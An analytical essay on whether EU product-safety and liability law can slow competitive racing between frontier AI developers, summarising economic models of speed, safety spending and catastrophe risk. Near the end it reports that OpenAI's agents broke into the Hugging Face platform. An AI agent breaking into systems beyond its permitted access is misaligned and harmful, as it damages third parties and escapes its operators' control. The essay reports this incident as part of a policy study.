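# Whether product-safety regulation can restrain competitive racing between frontier AI developers

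## Product-safety law and what counts as a race

Product-safety regulation is law that lets a company sell a product only if it meets safety requirements, and that lets public authorities order the company to correct or withdraw it afterwards. The European Union has such rules for lifts, toys, machinery, fireworks, medical devices and many other goods, and in 2024 it extended the method to artificial intelligence (AI) with the AI Act. That Act contains the main binding rules on frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Legislators designed this kind of law for goods on sale, but frontier developers compete over how fast they can build more capable models. Whether the law can restrain that competition depends on how it works and on what "restrain" means.

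### How the law works, with a lift as the example

The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* is the official handbook on these rules and also gives their history. European legislators used to write the technical details of each product into the law itself, which required unanimity until 1986. On 7 May 1985 the Council of Ministers approved the New Approach, under which the law states only what a product must achieve and technical standards supply the detail. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 added common rules for testing bodies, safety markings and checks on goods already on sale.

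The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) governs lifts. Most of its duties fall on the installer, the company that takes responsibility for the lift's design, manufacture, installation and sale.

The European Parliament and Council set out the essential requirements for lifts in an annex. If ropes or chains carry the car, there must be at least two of them, each with its own anchorage. A separate device, independent of the ropes, must be able to stop a falling car at full load without harming the people inside. The car must not start until every landing door has closed and locked. Most of these provisions specify a result without prescribing how to engineer it. Where the state of the art cannot meet an objective, the lift must come as close to it as possible.

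European standards organisations turn the requirements into precise specifications called harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities presume that a lift built to that standard meets the requirements it covers. This "presumption of conformity" is the main reason companies follow the standards, which are voluntary. An installer may choose another technical solution but must then show that it meets the requirements.

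The company must then show that its product complies, through a procedure called conformity assessment. *The Blue Guide*, a Commission presentation (Deli-Vidács, 2024), notes that the preferred procedure for products of low to medium risk involves no outside examiner. Lifts must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products of that kind. The notified body can examine a representative model and then inspect each lift that the installer builds to the same design, verify a single lift, or approve and audit the installer's quality system. If a design fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give its reasons. If the lift passes, the installer signs a declaration of conformity, fixes the CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU requirements) in the lift car and keeps the technical file for ten years.

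All of this must be complete when the installer places the lift on the market, which means supplying it for use in the EU, for payment or free of charge. The European Commission calls this moment "the most decisive point in time" for applying product law. The concept applies to each individual product, not to a type, so if the rules change, a new unit of an old model must meet the new rules, while a compliant unit that the company has already sold can usually stay in circulation. Much of what happens before a product is placed on the market lies outside the law. A company does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the law for that sector covers own use, as the law on machinery does. Handing over a pre-production unit for testing or keeping finished goods in its own warehouse does not count either.

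After the sale, national authorities carry out market surveillance, from checking paperwork to running laboratory tests. An authority with sufficient reason to think a lift is dangerous evaluates it and, if it does not comply, orders the installer to fix it within a reasonable period. If the installer fails to do so, the authority can prohibit the use of the lift or recall it, which means dismantling it and disposing of it safely rather than having the customer send it back, as with most goods. If neither another member state nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take appropriate measures of their own. Authorities can also act against a lift that meets every requirement but still endangers people. In return, no member state may obstruct the sale of lifts that comply.

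These powers are only as effective as the checks behind them, and authorities check few products. Ashton (2026) reports in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, a level the Commission itself judged "insufficient". In 2025 authorities raised 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products, 13% more than the year before. When customs and surveillance authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces that spring, laboratory tests found 84% of products dangerous. The authorities had picked goods they already suspected, so the figure does not describe products in general, but it shows that goods can reach buyers without meeting the requirements.

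None of these steps regulates how quickly a lift company develops its next model. The company may release a new design every ten years or every ten weeks, double its engineering staff, or begin work on a successor before the current model has left the factory. The rules can still delay a product in practice, because assessment takes time and engineers must revise a design that fails. But the delay is a by-product, and an installer who can satisfy the notified body sooner may sell sooner.

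The EU is revising this framework to address what happens to products after their first sale, and development before the sale is not among the revision's main themes. A 2022 evaluation found that the New Legislative Framework concentrates on the moment a product first reaches the market, which suits repaired and recycled goods badly. According to Ashton, the Commission planned to propose new legislation in the third quarter of 2026.

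Product-safety law sets conditions that a product must meet before anyone buys it. It is easily confused with liability law, which makes a producer pay after a defective product has injured someone, and with limits on development, which restrict research or training itself, whether or not the company ever sells the result.

### From lifts to AI models

The AI Act applies the same method to software. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, with nine prohibited practices at the top and a large group of systems with little or no risk at the bottom. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or an AI component in robot-assisted surgery, fall in between. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that for these systems, legislators kept the familiar sequence of essential requirements,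 voluntary standards and presumption of conformity.

Product-safety law fits AI less well than it fits lifts. One essential requirement is that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a test for that is much harder to write than a test for a lift's rope. Pouget and Zuhdi trace part of the difficulty to the technology. Engineers can break an engine or a conventional program into components, check each one and then validate the combination. They cannot do this with a machine-learning system, so its makers have to rely on intensive testing of its behaviour, and good test results are a weak guide to how it will behave in new situations.

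The method is even harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis the Brussels think tank published in 2024 as the law neared adoption, explains that product-safety regulation works for products with a single purpose because an assessor can examine the risks of that purpose. A lift only moves people and goods between floors, but nobody can list in advance all the uses of a model that can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The AI Act has a separate set of duties for such models, with heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

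Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and it is a rough indicator of how capable the model will be. According to estimates Bruegel cited in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 25 times as many as Meta's Llama 2, which took about 8 × 10²³.

Capability research enables models to do more, for instance through better training methods or better data. Safety research investigates whether models behave dangerously and how to prevent it. The two overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

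A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numerical parameters that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Recalling such a model would have little effect, because an authority cannot retrieve files that thousands of people have copied.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and the best of these, from Moonshot, trails the best American models by some months.

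### What counts as racing, and what it would mean to restrain it

Developers are racing, in the sense used here, when they move faster or do less safety work than they would choose if each were sure that the same rule bound all of them. A company can develop quickly without racing. Its customers may want the product, it may see little danger, and it might keep the same pace if it had no rivals. Nobody can directly observe what developers would do under a shared rule, so much of the argument about racing rests on economic models of competition and on what developers say about their rivals.

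Restraining a race can mean protecting safety work. Testing takes time and money, so a developer that tests thoroughly may fall behind one that does not. A safety minimum requires every developer to reach a set level of testing, mitigation or safety research, which removes the advantage of doing less. Product law does this for lifts. An installer cannot undercut competitors by leaving out the device that stops a falling lift, because it is illegal to sell a lift without one.

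It can also mean slowing the growth of capabilities. People who want this usually want time for safety research to catch up, or for governments and employers to adapt. This goal depends on when a given capability first exists, and better testing of each model doesn't change that date unless the testing slows development.

A further aim is to reduce the reward for being first. Developers hurry because they expect an early lead to bring them customers, investors and staff. If the company that arrived second could expect to do nearly as well, they would all have less reason to hurry or skimp on tests. Some of the reward does not come through a market, because a developer whose newest model helps with its own research benefits before it has sold anything.

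A rule can achieve one of these aims and miss the others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that two developers each release a new model every six months. Each would like to spend six weeks on safety tests but spends only two, for fear that the other will get ahead. A law then requires both to test for six weeks. Neither now loses ground by testing properly, so the law has protected safety work. But the teams that train the next models still start on the same day as they would have without the law. Every model released under the law reaches customers four weeks later than it otherwise would, but releases are still six months apart, and capability grows at the same rate as before. The reward for being first also remains, because both companies face the same delay and whichever finishes training first still sells first.

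The example assumes that testing takes no resources away from development. If the extra tests occupy researchers or computers that capability research needs, or if a model fails and its developer has to retrain it, the safety minimum will slow development too. The size of the slowdown depends on how many resources testing and retraining use, relative to what the companies devote to getting ahead. Conversely, a cap on training compute could slow capability growth while leaving every developer free to release its models untested.

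## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

The two developers in the example cut their tests short because each feared that the other would get ahead. The heads of two real companies have described a similar problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down if its rivals did too.

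A company risks nothing by making such remarks, and we can't tell from them how much of its speed is due to its rivals. In economic models of the race, each developer does what is best for itself given what the others do. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. The size of the race is the difference between how fast developers move in this equilibrium and how fast they would move if they chose jointly.

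### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

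Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. Below full safety, the probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). It falls as µ rises, because cutting corners gains little when capability decides the race. It rises with enmity, e, and the number of teams, n, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being careless.

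Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when they know where they stand, because they can judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak drops its precautions to compensate. If all positions are public, the leader skimps on precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability counts for little. Extra teams also reduce the danger when capability counts for a lot and each team knows only its own position, because only weak teams gamble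 and the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

In this model, teams choose how careful to be but not how fast to work, so all the danger comes from neglected precautions. A law that forced every team to take full precautions (s = 1) would remove that danger completely, and the most capable team would still win. A safety minimum is less effective if speed itself is dangerous.

### What one more month of delay is worth

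*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that choose their speed during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer commits a constant share of it to capability research, safety research always receives 5%, and the rest serves customers. Better AI models speed up research, so the same computing power achieves ten times as much at the end of the period as at the start.

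The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI occurs. Part of it comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and this risk accumulates each month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The knowledge gained from safety research reduces both parts. A year of research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Slower development allows more safety research before the most dangerous models exist, but it also means more months of exposure to the risk from each model along the way.

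The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's central quantity is V, the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers H. If V is 1%, an extra month lowers H by 0.01 and raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1% of its previous value. In Gan's main scenario, V rises with the developers' speed. At high speed, dangerous models arrive while safety knowledge is still limited, so an extra month of learning removes a lot of hazard, whereas at low speed most of the hazard has already gone.

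A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. If none occurs, each of the N developers owns a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, such as commercial leadership. The developer that arrives first is the most likely to win the prize, but not certain to. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. The prize's share of everything the industry has at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB).

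A developer's payoff is the chance that no catastrophe happens, times a discount for waiting, times the expected value of its business and its chance of winning the prize. Because these terms are multiplied, the percentage change in the payoff from a month's delay is the sum of the percentage changes in each term.

Take first a common rule, which sets one research share for everybody. A month of delay then lowers the hazard from all developers at once, by V in total, and costs them r, the monthly discount rate. Nobody's odds of winning the prize change, because everybody arrives a month later. The developers gain from waiting another month as long as

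V ≥ r.

Now let each developer choose for itself, but award the prize by lottery, so that speed earns nothing. One developer's models carry only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N, while it still loses r. It accepts the month only if V/N ≥ r, that is, if

V ≥ Nr.

The group would gain from any month of delay worth more than r, but each developer refuses the delay unless it is worth N times r. This happens because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

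Finally, restore the contest. Starting from level positions, each developer wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the developer's whole expected stake, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer accepts the month only if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplied through by N, the condition for a racing developer is

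V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan assumes three developers (N = 3), a monthly discount rate of 0.25% (r), κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under the common rule, developers keep slowing until another month of delay is worth only 0.25%. Separate developers who aren't in a contest stop slowing at 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%. Racing raises that threshold by 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under the common rule. At that point, a developer that waited another month would lower everyone's cumulative hazard by about 2.75%. It would lose the same amount, 0.25% to discounting and 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, so it has no reason to wait.

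### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Because V falls as development slows, each of these thresholds corresponds to a development speed. Gan also works out a case in which developers compete for the prize but take into account all the hazard their own research adds.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
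| Contest, no hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) Research continues even at a share of 0.06% because computing power keeps doubling, and after 69 months each developer has almost 3,000 times as much as at the start. Few governments would hold research that low for nearly six years, and much of the benefit depends on the length of the delay. If the common rule may postpone the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe is 47%, with a 7.7% share and a 30-month takeoff.

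The share of the race due to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the distance to the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the distance to the contest. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The two shares differ so much because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard it causes gives every gain from speed three times the weight relative to that hazard, and the largest of those gains is the prize.

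The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculations with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer then turns down a month of delay unless it is worth at least 1.7%, about seven times the threshold under the common rule. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. At this level of danger, the hazard externality explains more of the race than the prize does.

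These results bear on the third sense of restraint, a smaller reward for being first. When a head start is worth half as much (κ halved), the three developers in Gan's model put 8% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 29 months and run a 49% risk, even though no rule limits their speed. When it is worth twice as much, they put in the maximum of 95%, finish in under 15 months and run an 81% risk.

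Full publication would go further. If every developer released its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would improve everyone's models. The contest and the hazard externality would both disappear, and developers would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, companies release findings after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish.

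### What Gan assumed and where the results fail

These figures are judgments and assumptions, not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are the AI Futures Project's judgments, taken from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group's set of proposals for regulation. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then chose κ so that racing developers would pick exactly 50%. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a developer's chance of leading the market.

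This procedure largely determines in advance how important the contest looks. If developers put half their computing power into research when a month of delay is worth 8.3%, and discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75%, it attributes the rest to the contest. Gan acknowledges this, but the same term would also include any other motive for speed, such as a sincere belief that the danger is small.

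That belief would change the explanation. At a full-speed probability of 10%, a month of delay at the 50% share is worth only 0.63%, below the 0.75% at which developers stop slowing even with no prize to win. They would go faster than Gan assumed even without a contest, and if the probability is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits the 50% share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10%, although those answers do not assume a takeoff at full speed. A common rule would still slow developers down at these levels, since 0.63% is more than 0.25%, but the reason for having one would then be the hazard externality.

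These results also depend on safety research producing knowledge during the added time. If it produced none, V would be negative at every speed, because delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and developers would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule. Short takeoffs cause a milder version of this problem. In a nine-month takeoff, the same total danger falls in half the time, so each month at a given level is riskier and moving faster avoids more exposure. With takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle on 50%. If κ stays at 0.075, they race at the 95% maximum. The main results hold in a 36-month takeoff, where the common rule extends the period to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%.

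The model's common rule maximises only the developers' joint payoff. It excludes what customers gain from getting better models sooner, which would justify more speed, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would justify less. Developers also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot react to one another. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, removing the contest first still closed between 69% and 96% of the gap.

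### The number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add danger, and Gan's main scenario gives the same result. Each new developer gives the others one more rival whose prize they can take, and each developer then takes into account a smaller fraction of the industry's hazard. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk; three put in 50% and run 75%; four put in the maximum and run 81%. These figures assume that adding developers does not make the industry as a whole more dangerous at the same research share. If each developer instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as developers join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed, from one developer to five.

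Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

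Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Extra resources always bring AGI forward. They reduce the risk when the number of firms is below this threshold, because a firm with spare resources can improve both speed and safety, but raise the risk when it is above. A cap on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe.

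In some models, adding competitors does not increase the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, studied a contest in which additional players reduce recklessness and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. The danger there comes from having a second competitor at all. The same is true in Gan's formula, where with N = 1 the racing condition reduces to V ≥ r, the condition for the common rule. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that rivalry can also cause delay. An advantage for the first mover leads firms to deploy too early, but a firm may instead wait to learn from a competitor's experiments at no cost to itself. The case for believing that developers race is thus stronger than the case for merging them or keeping new ones out.

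### Whether shared danger makes developers slow down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which fear of a catastrophe that would ruin every developer does not slow them down. The players decide when to deploy a dangerous system, and the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe does a player the same harm whoever causes it, so the harm does not affect the choice between moving first and moving second. Even a catastrophe ten times worse would not change when they deploy. In Gan's model the severity does matter, because a developer lowers the total hazard a little by slowing down. The models differ on whether one company's restraint makes the world safer or just lets another take the same risk.

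The incentive to race also depends on how much a country loses by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, where a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, with W being the winner's advantage. A country that wins by racing has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it values catastrophe at 0, winning by racing is worth 0.85 on average, so losing safely is at least as good whenever W is 0.15 or less. In that case, self-interest alone favours a halt.

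*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops Gan's assumption that speeds stay constant. Two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

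In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Two firms can both race, or both keep level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Compared with pacing, racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profits and exposes both to λ. If λ is smaller than that gain, the firms cannot keep pacing permanently, because either one does better by racing whatever the other does. If a firm's rival will race no matter what, pacing lowers the firm's profit growth rate by (1 − g)α. This is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because the rival keeps taking its business, so the firm keeps racing unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

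Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises with distance above the threshold, and is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and then races again. So it races, although both firms would be better off if both paced. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing forever is not.

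Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or firms are more patient, and harder when a firm can hide its progress for a while. "Low" danger in this model means low relative to profits. Firms count only the income they would lose in a disaster, so they may still race when the public would find the danger intolerable.

Between the cutoffs, both firms already prefer restraint, so a law would have to convince each that the other will slow down, but it would not have to make restraint profitable. Below the lower cutoff, either firm could profit by exceeding the pace the law set, so the law would have to hold both to that pace for as long as the danger lasts.

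## What compulsory safety work and liability do to the race

A safety minimum leaves developers free to choose their speed. Gan tested such a rule by raising the share of computing power that all three developers in the model devote to safety research from 5% in the main scenario to 10% and then 25%, with everything else unchanged.

| Share for safety research | Share for capability research when racing | Takeoff period when racing | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability of catastrophe under a common rule |
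|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | about 17 months | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% (the maximum) | about 16 months | 53.6% | 4.1% |

(The 17 and 16 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) Using five times as much computing power for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points. This is a large reduction, close to the 28 points that a common rule achieves if it may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year. But the developers also move faster than before, and the risk is still above 50%.

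### Why developers speed up

The gain is limited partly because safety research has diminishing returns. Half the learning in Gan's model needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Multiplying the share by five therefore makes learning only about 62% faster.

The rest of the explanation is that developers speed up. With more safety research, a racing developer still accepts a month of delay only if it is worth at least 8.3%. But the extra safety knowledge removes some of the hazard that another month of waiting would have removed, so at the old speed a month of delay is now worth less than 8.3%. Each developer therefore gains by going faster until a month is worth 8.3% again.

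Gan found the same offset when safety research became more productive. If each month of it yields 1.5 times as much knowledge, the risk drops from 75% to 51% if developers keep their old speed. But they raise their capability research to 78% of computing power, which brings the risk back up to 59% and cancels about a third of the reduction. Across the higher yields Gan tried, this response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction. Less productive safety research speeds up the race too. At three quarters of the original yield, developers put the maximum of 95% of computing power into capability research, because they learn too little by waiting.

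Some of this is an artefact of the model. At a safety share of 25%, the developers spend the other 75% on capability research and leave nothing for customers. They can do this because the model omits any income earned during the takeoff period, which a real company needs. The extra safety work also takes computing power only from customers, so the model leaves out the delay that occurs when safety work takes resources from capability research. The model also can't show the benefit of a law that prevents neglect of safety, the danger that Armstrong and colleagues studied, because Gan's developers can't cut their safety share to get ahead.

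The offset also depends on the rule prescribing effort, whereas product law usually prescribes a result. If a law capped the probability of catastrophe, a developer that sped up would have to do more safety research to stay under the cap, and could not trade the gains from safer methods for speed. A regulator would have to measure that probability, and there is no agreed way to do so.

### What one careful developer achieves

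A developer that slows down voluntarily reduces the risk much less than a law that imposes the same restraint on everyone. Gan had one of the three developers adopt the common rule's research share of 0.06% and let the other two respond freely. They cut their own shares only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the restraint binds all three. Milder restraint does no better. If one developer cuts its research share to 10%, its rivals stay at 46% and the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three make the cut.

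With one competitor out of contention, each rival already expects to win the prize about half the time, so it has slightly less to gain from a lead and slows down a little. The careful developer finishes about four years after its rivals. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning falls from one in three to roughly 1%. Few boards would accept that, and a pledge by all three developers would not last, since each would gain by breaking it.

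### When a rule against unsafe work helps

Whether a safety rule also slows a race depends on whether careless work is faster. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that it is. In its model, two developers compete over a number of rounds for supremacy in a field of AI, which brings a large prize. A developer that works safely pays a cost in each round and advances at speed 1. One that ignores safety pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Each round also brings a smaller income from the market, which an unsafe developer loses for that round if others find out.

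These developers copy whoever is doing better, whereas Gan's work out their best strategy. The model uses evolutionary game theory to show which behaviour spreads through the population. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others begin safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

Suppose first that the prize is close and far larger than the income along the way. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe developers also share it, s times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, if

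p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour spreads only under a stricter condition. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one and half when it meets another unsafe one, which makes 3/2 over the two encounters. A safe developer gets half against its own kind and nothing against the other. The unsafe developer's 3/2 arrives s times sooner and survives with probability 1 − p, so safety prevails only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

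p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless work is one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger to themselves is enough to make developers work safely without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all earn more if they all worked safely, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and it is the only range in which they find that enforcing safety improves the outcome. Below 0.33, developers as a group earn more by taking the risk, so a safety rule leaves them worse off. The dilemma zone grows with more than two developers, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless developer who wins.

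If the prize is a long way off, the income from each round matters more, and so does the chance of losing that income. Safe developers then do well in most conditions. Where individual and joint interests conflict, developers can be more cautious than is good for the group, rather than less. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would help in that case.

The size of the prize also affects which penalties work. When the prize is close, the results do not change even if a developer caught working unsafely also loses its market income in every later round. Losing sales does little to deter a company that can still win a much larger prize.

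Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, summarises later work on sanctions. Punishing all unsafe conduct reduces it in the dilemma zone, but also suppresses profitable risk-taking where the danger is low. Sanctions avoid most of this over-regulation if they apply only where developers have first voluntarily committed to safety.

The warning about over-regulation carries less weight for catastrophic risks, because "better" in these models means only that the developers earn more on average. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which a disaster harms the other racers, but they did not include harm to anyone outside the race.

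### Liability for defective AI

Liability can also make developers take account of harm to others. A company that expects to pay for the damage its product does has a reason to prevent that damage, even where no safety rule specifies how.

The main EU law on the subject is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them within the new ones. AI models that are updated often could therefore come under the new rules sooner than a machine would.

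An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Mandatory safety rules therefore strengthen liability, because breaking one makes a later claim easier to win.

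Several limits on liability matter for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Property and data used purely for professional purposes do not count. A company escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The second defence might cover a new and unexpected failure of an advanced model, which is the kind that people worried about catastrophe have in mind.

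The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, called the withdrawal a mistake in an opinion article for the policy institute CEPA. Zenner points out that people harmed by AI cannot see the logs or training choices they would need to prove a claim under national law, and that those laws differ among the 27 member states. A start-up that adapts a developer's model for a particular use may also have to accept contract terms that make it liable for the result.

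The argument returned after several incidents with AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that some of these incidents raised the question of who pays for harm done during testing and before commercial deployment. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its withdrawal of the proposal when the Parliament debated AI rules on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,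 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### What liability could do to the race

Gan does not model liability, so applying the model to it requires interpretation. On the most natural reading, liability acts on the hazard externality. A developer that had to pay for all the danger it creates for others would no longer ignore two thirds of the hazard from its own models. The contest would remain, because liability penalizes causing harm but not arriving first. This is Gan's case of a contest without the hazard externality, where the probability of catastrophe is 33%, compared with 6% under the common rule.

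Liability might in principle do more than this, because it could also cover harm to people outside the industry, which Gan leaves out. If a developer expected to compensate everyone harmed, the payments could exceed even the value of winning the race.

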